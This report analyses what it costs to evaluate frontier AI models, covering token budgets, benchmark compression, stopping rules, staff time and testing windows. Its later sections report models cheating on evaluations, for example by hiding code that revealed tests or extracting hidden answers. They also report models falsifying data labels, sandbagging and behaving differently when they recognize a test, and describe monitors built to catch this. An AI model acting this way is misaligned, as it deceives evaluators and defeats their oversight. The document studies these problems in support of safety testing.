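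AISI had estimated in February that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing 5.9-fold per year. If an agency lengthened its tasks to keep pace, the tokens needed per run would, by the formula, grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold each year. If token prices and the number of runs stayed the same, the cost of the short cyber tasks would rise from $7,800 to about $27,000 to $46,000 after one year.

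More efficient models could reduce that increase. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models wrote fewer tokens on tasks they could solve in four of six benchmarks. But most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more often. Falling prices would do little to lower the cost of testing models at the frontier.

The cost of week-long tasks is especially uncertain. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, which represents 20 hours of human work, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If token use grows in proportion to task length, a 40-hour task would take 60 million tokens, or about $51 at the rate AISI paid for Opus. But on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost $850 at the same rate. A suite of 50 week-long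 tasks, each run ten times, could therefore cost between $25,000 and $425,000 per model.

Some researchers already test fewer tasks so they can run each one for longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems 100 million tokens per task and five attempts at each, but its computing budget allowed only 14 tasks. Those 280 attempts add up to 28 billion tokens. A public agency that made the same choice would learn more about how the model performs on each task but have less evidence about how it performs across a field.

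### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Since giving a model more tokens often keeps improving its results, an evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. One candidate uses the cost per success, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one of Irregular's tests, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In another, the success rate was 4.16% and each run cost $40.18, so a success cost about $965. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved, because many attackers could afford those amounts.

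AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several token budgets and finding the lowest. With a very small budget, the model rarely succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lets more runs succeed, and the cost per success falls. Eventually the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong, and it rises again. An invented example shows how the rule works.

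| Token budget | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4% | $0.80 | $20 |
| 10 million | 20% | $3 | $15 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

The rule selects 10 million tokens. That is sensible for someone who wants the most successes for the money, but an agency that wants to know the most a model can do would miss a third of the successes. Repeating short attempts won't always recover them, because a task that takes at least 30 million tokens can't be solved by any number of 10-million-token attempts. AISI's late successes suggest that some of its tasks are like this, and an average across a whole suite can hide them.

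Applying the rule also costs money, because the evaluator has to spend past the cheapest point to find it. The rule can save money on later tests, but the best budget may change with each new model. If a model never succeeds at a task, the cost per success is undefined. In that case, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2.

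Irregular acknowledges that a real attacker may have better tools or pay different prices. Cost also matters less when a single failed attempt would alert the target. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) says that evaluations of security agents commonly measure peak ability under generous budgets, whereas AISI worries that typical budgets are too small. The two concerns are compatible if evaluators report the success rate and the cost at each budget.

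*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, uses a chart from METR to compare agents' costs with human wages. Ord took the cost of a task that a model completes half the time and divided it by the hours a human would need to do it. At their lowest, the models' costs ranged from $0.40 to $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer.

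Costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. Ord cautions that METR's prices for OpenAI models were partly estimates and may have been several times too high. The models are also old, so the pattern of rising costs is more useful than the dollar amounts.

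Ord's analysis also shows why the cost of testing a model is a poor measure of what its abilities cost to use. METR deliberately runs its tests until performance levels off, and sometimes spends many times what the model needed to reach that level. But an evaluator who stops too early can miss the gains that need the least extra computing. In a reply to a forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord estimated by eye that some models' time horizons at first grew as fast as the fifth power of computing.

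Tests of AI research ability can benefit from much higher spending than short cyber tasks can. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which paying people becomes more cost-effective than paying for an agent. It applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that individual models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars. METR had not tested the newest models, which might do better. Measuring such a horizon requires spending thousands of dollars on a single problem, hundreds of times AISI's average for a cyber run.

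AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model complete new tasks. This may not give a stopping point soon for the strongest models, because in May AISI expected performance on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Irregular suggests setting the limit by what a relevant attacker could afford. If an agency wanted to know what someone could do with $1,000 per task, it would have to be willing to spend that much on each task the model failed to solve. For 78 tasks, it could spend up to $78,000, ten times the cost of the short tasks in the illustrative bill.

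## Experiments on making evaluation cheaper

An evaluator can spend less on inference by using fewer tasks, running each task fewer times, or sharing results so that nobody pays for the same runs twice. Experiments have found large savings for short questions and for comparisons between models, but smaller or less certain savings for the long agent tasks needed to test for dangerous abilities.

### Fewer tasks

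Question-and-answer benchmarks shrink the most. In 2023, researchers reanalyzed HELM, the Stanford project that had cost about $100,000. According to Hugging Face, they could cut its computing 100- to 200-fold and keep nearly the same ranking of models. Their Flash-HELM procedure gives every model a small test and uses more computing only for those near the top. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, cut MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, to 100 questions and still estimated scores with an error of about 2%. Such large cuts are possible because most questions do little to separate one model from another.

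Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simple filter on eight of them, keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. The filter is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the information its result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%, so very hard tasks are of little use for ranking agents.

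On seven of the benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the rankings largely intact. On the six benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $450 of the roughly $720 it costs to test a typical agent. The filter failed on the eighth benchmark, which tests scientific coding, because only about four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and each remaining task still requires a long run. Results also depend on the scaffold, so tasks that distinguished well between earlier agents may not do so for a new agent with different tools. Hugging Face found no general method for compressing benchmarks in which the agent trains models.

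*Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by accepting some error. It predicted an agent's full score from 20 tasks, using records of how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. This cut the number of tasks 24-fold for APEX-Agents, a 480-task benchmark of professional work, and 40-fold for an 800-task test of software tool use. The predictions were off by about 4 points on average and ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of agents correctly. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on all of APEX-Agents costs about $10,900, so running it on 20 tasks would cost about $450 if those tasks were of average price.

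The APEX-Agents result is uncertain because the researchers had only 26 agents, and each trial ranked about five that the method had not seen. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that such predictions get less accurate when a new model differs a lot from earlier ones, as a frontier model often does. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models and found that a small test of the new model helped more than data on additional older models.

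A safety agency mainly needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. Even a perfect ranking would not show this, because two correctly ranked models may both be able to do it, or neither may. In Ndzomga's experiments, the best selection methods gave a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, however the agents were divided for the test. But the share of variation in the actual scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% to as low as 54%. Ndzomga advises against using the filter when an evaluator needs to make claims about absolute ability.

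The filter works mainly because it drops the hardest tasks, which nearly every agent fails. In a safety test, a task that every earlier model failed may be the most important one, because the first success would reveal a new ability. The filter also needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, which a newly written test doesn't have. An agency could still use a shortened suite to decide which models below the frontier to examine more closely.

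### Fewer runs

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each task. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that sets this number during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method, which relies on a credible interval. This is a range that contains the model's true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default), given the results so far and the tool's statistical assumptions.

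1. The evaluator sets a target width for the interval. A width of 5 percentage points makes the estimate precise to within about 2.5 points either way.
2. The model attempts the tasks in random order, so that a series of easy ones at the start does not distort the estimate.
3. As results arrive, optstop calculates intervals at two levels. One covers the success rate on a single task, based on repeated runs of it. The other covers the average across a group of tasks, such as a whole benchmark, and allows for some tasks being harder than others.
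4. Under the precision rule, optstop stops when an interval is narrower than the target. For a single task, that ends the repeats. For a group, it ends the whole test, including any tasks the model has not yet tried.
5. Under the stabilization rule, optstop also stops if the interval is still too wide but has almost ceased to narrow. It checks this by fitting a line to the most recent widths.
6. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, a safeguard multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. To meet a 5-point target, the real interval must then be narrower than 1 point.

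If neither stopping rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining each of three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks run ten times, or roughly 2,000 runs. The tool would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and by 59% to 84% where scoring was pass or fail. Its scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

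These experiments had favorable conditions. They used public benchmarks with short tasks, such as exam questions and writing exercises, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that a test with fewer planned runs may save a smaller share of them, though skipping a run saves more when runs are long.

None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. It continued to 910 runs with the safeguard on and estimated 0.8%, close to the 0.65% in the data. But this test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. Under the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

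Another risk for safety tests is that the group rule can end a test before the model has tried every task. In one setting, optstop would have stopped after 54 runs, which covered only 54 of the 200 tasks. That was enough to estimate the average, but in a security test, the one task that shows a new ability could be among the 146 the model never tried. An agency can look for such problems before relying on optstop, since the tool can also analyze finished tests or report where it would have stopped without ending the test.

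### Telling 0% from 2%

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is 0.98ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of no success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 149 | 4.9% |
| 228 | 1.0% |

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, ten runs will most likely all fail, just as they would for a model that can never do the task. Ruling out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence takes 149 failures in a row. Even then, the true rate could be 1%, and no number of runs can prove that it is zero.

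AISI paid an average of $10 per run for its short cyber tasks. At that price, 149 runs of one task cost $1,490, and 149 runs of each of 78 tasks would cost about $116,000, compared with $7,800 for ten runs of each. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can ever succeed can stop at the first success. With a 2% success rate and a limit of 149 runs, that takes about 48 runs on average. A reassuring result, in which the model never succeeds, costs the most because the evaluator has to pay for all 149 runs.

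Evaluators can also cut individual runs short. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained software on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new run would succeed or fail, and ended the run once the prediction was certain enough. For example, an agent that keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error message will probably fail. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping early cut steps by 26% and input tokens by about a third, and changed agents' scores by 1.1 points on average.

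However, about 3% of the runs that the software stopped as likely failures would have succeeded. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, with models absent from the training data, the figure was about 11% at the setting the researchers recommend. These errors barely change an average, but they could hide a rare dangerous success. Stopping runs early could also miss late successes like those AISI found when it raised its token budget to 50 million.

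### Shared results

Several organizations often pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a common format for evaluation results and a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They conservatively estimate that repeating the runs behind the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression techniques combined, but gives no calculation.

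Reusing a result is safe only when the user knows how the original evaluator ran the test. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the evaluators used different software. In the database, 98% of records don't name the service that ran the model. Security test results would be even harder to share publicly, since full records could reveal private tasks.

Independent reruns also catch mistakes. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which scored zero. The rerun produced real answers and a score that was low but above zero. On another benchmark, the two sets of runs contained different questions, although both had used the same procedure. Anyone who reused the official results to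 save money would have had these problems in their own data.

### Joint tests by governments

Public institutes can divide the work of a new assessment. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and AISI took part in an international exercise on testing agents in July 2025.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release, before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most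 severe outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

The other was The Last Ones, an AISI test that requires a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. If the institutes had made only five of those attempts to save money, they would have had an even chance of missing the success.

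The assessment reports neither costs nor a division of labor, but the possible saving on inference is limited. If two institutes would otherwise each run the same tests, running them once and splitting the bill saves each institute half. On the illustrative cyber bill of $8,650, each would save about $4,300, which is less than one technical employee costs for a week at the rate IFP assumes. A few days of coordination could cancel that saving. Shared expertise and access to models are better reasons for joint testing than lower computing costs.

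If the institutes run everything only once, one faulty setup can mislead both governments. To reduce this risk, the second institute could repeat a tenth of the runs. This would cost 1.1 times as much as one test, while repeating them all would cost twice as much, so it keeps 90% of the saving. The repeated sample would probably expose a fault that affects every run, such as empty answers, but could easily miss a rare one.

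### The effect on the full cost

Because these methods mainly reduce inference, their effect on the cost of an assessment depends on how much of that cost is inference:

share of total cost saved = inference's share of the cost × share of inference saved

The hypothetical agency described earlier has $6 million a year left after its fixed cost and spends $300,000 on each model, including $50,000 on inference. Cutting inference by 81%, the average saving in Pilditch's nine settings, would lower its marginal cost by 13.5% and let it test 23 models a year instead of 20. Halving the inference bill, which is closer to what the experiments on agents support, would allow 21, and free inference would allow 24. Fewer runs would also leave staff with fewer records to check, but none of these experiments measured that saving.

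The savings would matter more if tasks became much longer. Inference for the suite of 50 week-long tasks priced earlier could cost up to $425,000 per model. At that price, and with the same $250,000 for staff, inference would make up 63% of the marginal cost, and halving it would reduce the marginal cost by almost a third. But none of the experiments tested its method on tasks that long, and an agency that can afford only a few runs of each task has little room to cut runs.

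## Evaluators' accounts of staff and calendar time

Evaluators rarely publish how many hours their staff spend on a model, but their published procedures, dates and job advertisements allow a rough estimate of the staff cost. That estimate is much less exact than the computing bills, mainly because evaluators seldom state how many people took part.

### METR's procedure

METR gives the fullest account of the staff and calendar time an evaluation takes. Its main test uses software, machine-learning and security tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Staff first set up access to the model. For an unreleased model, they control who can use it and debug an unfamiliar connection. For a model that anyone can download, they must find a company that runs it correctly and, because METR's tasks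 are private, keeps no data.

Staff then try the model on a small development set of tasks. They choose a scaffold, which may be a research tool or a commercial product such as Claude Code, and fix problems that make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's usual scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks.

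Next, the model attempts every task in the main suite six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs fixing.

When the runs finish, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then read the flagged runs and decide the scores. The whole process takes one to two weeks or more, and the model is running for only a small part of that time.

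Staff also read failed runs, since a faulty task may have caused the failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max they found seven faulty tasks, some of which relied on tools the agent did not have. Leaving those out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The schedule of that assessment depended heavily on the developer. METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR the second version was final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. It had also waited five days for answers to its most important questions about how OpenAI had trained the model. An agency would have to pay its staff for time spent waiting and repeating tests.

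### How long evaluators get

Some developers use a new model's system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, to report how long outsiders had access. The blogger miclchen collected these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and checked some of them by hand. The table adds details from METR and from Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists Apollo's assessments up to October 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from all three sources.

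| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access or testing time | Scope | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | Autonomous abilities | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Autonomous abilities | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Autonomous abilities | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Automating AI research, operating outside human control, sabotage | — |
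| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | Several weeks | Attacks on the model | More than 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Apollo: deception, deliberate underperformance, test recognition | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Automating AI research, operating outside human control | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | — | — |
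| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Included two to three days or more of attacks on the model | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology and biosecurity | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | — |

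These periods only roughly indicate working time. As miclchen points out, an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to test. Many developers disclose no period, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard that METR helped develop, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. Apart from Microsoft's "several weeks", none of the periods in the table is that long.

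The table can't show by itself that access is shrinking, because it compares different evaluators doing different work. Short access periods are also not new, since METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. But some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it. Staff who reach the cap have to wait, which uses up calendar time.

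Apollo ran out of time when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version 12 days before the launch and a second two days later, and had less time to test than those dates suggest. Its staff cost for that model may have been low, but it declined to give a formal assessment, expecting that the experiments it still needed would take a long time to develop.

### Team size

The table's only figure for team size is more than 70 people, at Microsoft, which miclchen describes as OpenAI's largest investor and therefore not an independent tester. For a different kind of project, METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two cases that differ this much don't establish the usual size of a team.

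Author lists are weak evidence of team size. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. It has five authors, which is a plausible size for a small specialist team, but an author list can leave out engineers and managers and include people who contributed only a few days. According to METR's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*, the entire organization had about 30 people in mid-2025, which is an upper limit on the staff it could then have assigned to an evaluation.

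### From weeks to dollars

A simple formula turns calendar time into money:

staff cost = people × weeks × (yearly cost of one employee / 52)

The yearly cost of an employee should be the loaded salary, which is pay plus the employer's spending on pensions, insurance, taxes and overheads. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. Pay at the middle of the five levels is about £110,000, and AISI adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base part of that pay, or about £17,900. The total is roughly £128,000, or $170,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, before payroll taxes and office costs.

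METR pays much more. Its advertisement for people who run its tests, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, lists a salary of $286,000 to $503,000. METR (2026) offers about $286,000 to $429,000 for an engineer to maintain its evaluation systems. On its *Careers* page, METR also promises to match retirement savings up to 8% of salary, which would bring the highest of these salaries to at most $543,000, again before taxes and insurance. IFP assumes $350,000 with overheads, which is between AISI's figure and METR's highest.

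| Case | People (assumed) | Weeks | Yearly cost per person | Staff cost | Staff cost at $350,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 1 | $170,000 | $9,800 | $20,200 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | $350,000 | $67,300 | $67,300 |
| High | 10 | 4 | $543,000 | $418,000 | $269,000 |

One and two weeks are the ends of the range METR gives as its minimum, and four weeks is the EU's 20 business days. All three team sizes are assumptions. Five is the number of authors listed on the AISI study, and three and ten are lower and higher guesses.

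The high case costs about 43 times as much as the low one. Differences in pay account for a factor of about three, and the number of person-weeks, which rises from 3 to 40, accounts for the remaining factor of about 13. An agency knows its own pay scale, so it mainly needs to find out how many person-weeks an evaluation takes. Evaluators could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of person-weeks with each result.

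The hypothetical agency described earlier could pay for about 37 person-weeks per model. That is close to the high case here, so its budget would suit a deep assessment better than a standard one.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate costs. It assumes that everyone works on one model full time, but METR's advertisement describes staff who also build software, write for different audiences and sometimes run many evaluations at once. On the other hand, it leaves out the planning that AISI finishes before a model arrives and treats every week of the year as a working week. AISI gives its staff at least 33 days of leave and public holidays, and counting only the weeks they work would raise its estimated costs by about 15%.

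A published window can also leave out a lot of the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside four companies and has a one-month assessment window, from February 16 to March 16. In its job advertisement, METR says it spent three months on the program. Writing private reports for each company and agreeing on what to publish probably took much of the extra time. An assessment of one model involves fewer parties, so the gap should be smaller, but the EU's 20 days or METR's two weeks may still omit work that staff do before and after.

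### Whether people cost more than computing

In the middle case, staff cost $67,300. Computing for the illustrative cyber test cost $8,650 at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 prices, or about $17,300 at GPT-6 Astra prices. One full run of the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940.

A test like METR's could cost more. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit it had set until then. If all 1,000 runs had used the full amount, at the 85 cents per million tokens that AISI's Opus runs cost, they would have cost $27,200. They surely used fewer tokens, since many of METR's tasks are short and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

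At IFP's rate, $27,200 pays for about four person-weeks, so staff cost more than computing in any such test that takes more than four person-weeks, as METR's probably does. In the low case, a small team on AISI's pay costs $9,800, only slightly more than the computing for the cyber test.

Computing costs more than staff time when tests need many repeats or very long runs. Ruling out a 2% success rate on each of AISI's 78 cyber tasks would take about $116,000 of computing, equal to the cost of 17 person-weeks of staff time. A suite of week-long tasks would cost $425,000 by the highest estimate, equal to 63 person-weeks. Some testers told Axios that security benchmarks were becoming too expensive because larger tests use more and more computing.

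METR's accounts cannot show what share of an agency's spending would go to computing, because companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR tokens. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments. An agency that had to buy its tokens would spend a larger share of its money on computing than METR does.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports the token cost of one exercise and describes the human work involved. Staff from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. The project used less than £1,000 of tokens. For under £150, one model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data.

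AISI did not say how many people took part, but the three teams must have included more than one person. Employing one person at the middle of AISI's pay scale for two weeks costs about £4,900, five times the token bill.

The method that was easiest to set up needed the most human time. AISI had a coding agent read the platform's source code and report any security flaws. It produced more reports of serious flaws than the other methods, but many described problems that were minor, impossible to exploit, or already handled elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort them. Running the model as an agent inside the system took more preparation but gave more conclusive results.

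This exercise supports the claim about staff costs only in part. AISI was looking for unknown flaws in a real system, so there was no answer key and engineers had to judge each report. In a capture-the-flag test, software can score most runs. AISI also didn't need to repeat a large suite many times, which kept the token bill low. The exercise is therefore more like expert attacks on a model and the checking of suspicious runs than like automated testing. Money may not be the only limit on such expert work, because the Frontier Model Forum reports that people who combine knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with skill in elicitation are scarce.

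### Automated review and more cheating

AI can already do some of the reading. METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of those. METR does not report reading times, but if two people each spent an illustrative half hour on every run, reading all 385 runs would take 385 hours, and reading only the flagged runs would take 27 hours. At IFP's rate, the cost would fall from about $65,000 to $4,500. The monitor reduced the number of runs to read by 93%, regardless of the time spent on each.

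The monitor caught 95% of known cheating by earlier models. Its performance on a new model is less certain, because that model may cheat in new ways. METR also used a GPT-5 monitor to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. That monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, and all seven runs it flagged this time were false alarms. People still have to reject false alarms and look for what the monitors missed.

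Models are also cheating more, which makes the job harder. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A reviewer needs to understand both the task and the software around it to recognize such tricks.

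The estimated time horizon now depends heavily on how METR scores these runs. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 14 confirmed cases of cheating had changed the estimate by only about an hour.

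Cheating may matter most on the long tasks that evaluators increasingly need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Runs on such tasks also tend to have the longest records to read. If the number and length of suspicious runs grow as fast as automated review improves, even much better software could leave total staff costs no lower.

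Other automation saves engineering time. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests in the cloud. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its outside users include at least one government unit. An agency that adopts Hawk doesn't have to build such a system itself, but it still needs engineers to maintain its own copy.

### Models that recognize tests

Extra staff time is less useful when a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

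Running the same tests for longer would give a more precise rate but wouldn't show whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. To learn that, skilled evaluators have to read the model's reasoning, which Apollo could see on only two of its three days, and design situations that look more like ordinary use. Apollo reported the same problem with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. That model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it mentioned much more often that it was being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

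### Shorter testing windows

A shorter window can make an assessment look cheaper. In the middle case, five people working for two weeks do 50 days' work. If the developer allows only three days, the same five people can do 15 days' work. The staff cost falls from $67,300 to $20,200, but the agency leaves 70% of the work undone.

The agency would need 17 people to finish all of it in three days, even if they could divide the work perfectly. They couldn't, because METR's runs alone take about a day and reviewers have to wait for the results. The agency would also have to employ those people between releases. They could spend that time writing tasks or doing research, but their salaries would then be mostly a fixed cost.

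METR is hiring to increase its capacity, and acknowledges in its job advertisement that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed that a defined role in regulation would require. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has proposed running some tests earlier, while the developer is still training the model, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Earlier access would also give evaluators more time. But a developer can change the model after the test, and METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that staff would have to repeat some of the work.

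## The cost of building tests and studying people

Inference bills leave out some work, such as building tests and running human studies, that costs more than any bill described so far.

### Timing people on the tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, so it has to pay people to attempt its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which last seconds. For the rest, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. These professionals worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

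RE-Bench alone needed 71 attempts by human experts, according to Hugging Face. At 8 hours each, the attempts come to 568 hours, which would cost $56,800 at $100 an hour. By comparison, the chips that one AI agent uses in a pass through the benchmark cost at most $840.

The $100 rate comes from METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement from around the start of 2025. METR also offered bonuses based on the average time people took to finish the task. Anyone who succeeded earned an extra $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest earned another $100 per hour. In this invented example, the average is 4 hours.

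| Result | Hours worked | Base pay | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, fastest | 3 | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| Succeeds | 5 | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| Gives up | 4 | $400 | $0 | $400 |

METR would pay $2,000 for 12 hours of work, or $167 an hour, and get two usable times, 3 hours and 5 hours. It rates a task by the geometric mean of the successful times, so it would rate this one at √(3 × 5), or about 3.9 hours.

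METR probably paid less per hour than it advertised. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, and more on timing software and payments for tasks. Spread over 2,529 hours, $150,000 is about $59 an hour. At the advertised rate, the same hours would cost $253,000 before bonuses. METR had raised its pay shortly before the advertisement, which may explain the difference.

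Failed attempts are a large part of the expense. On HCAST, the largest of METR's three sets of tasks, people succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts, so METR paid for roughly eight attempts for every five usable completion times. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme contributed to the failures, because someone who was stuck could earn more by giving up and starting another task.

Longer tasks make all of this harder. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculated that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee also doubted that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. For the suite of 50 week-long tasks priced earlier, paying people $100 an hour for three attempts per task would cost $600,000. That is more than the highest estimate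 for running one model on the suite, although the agency would pay it only once.
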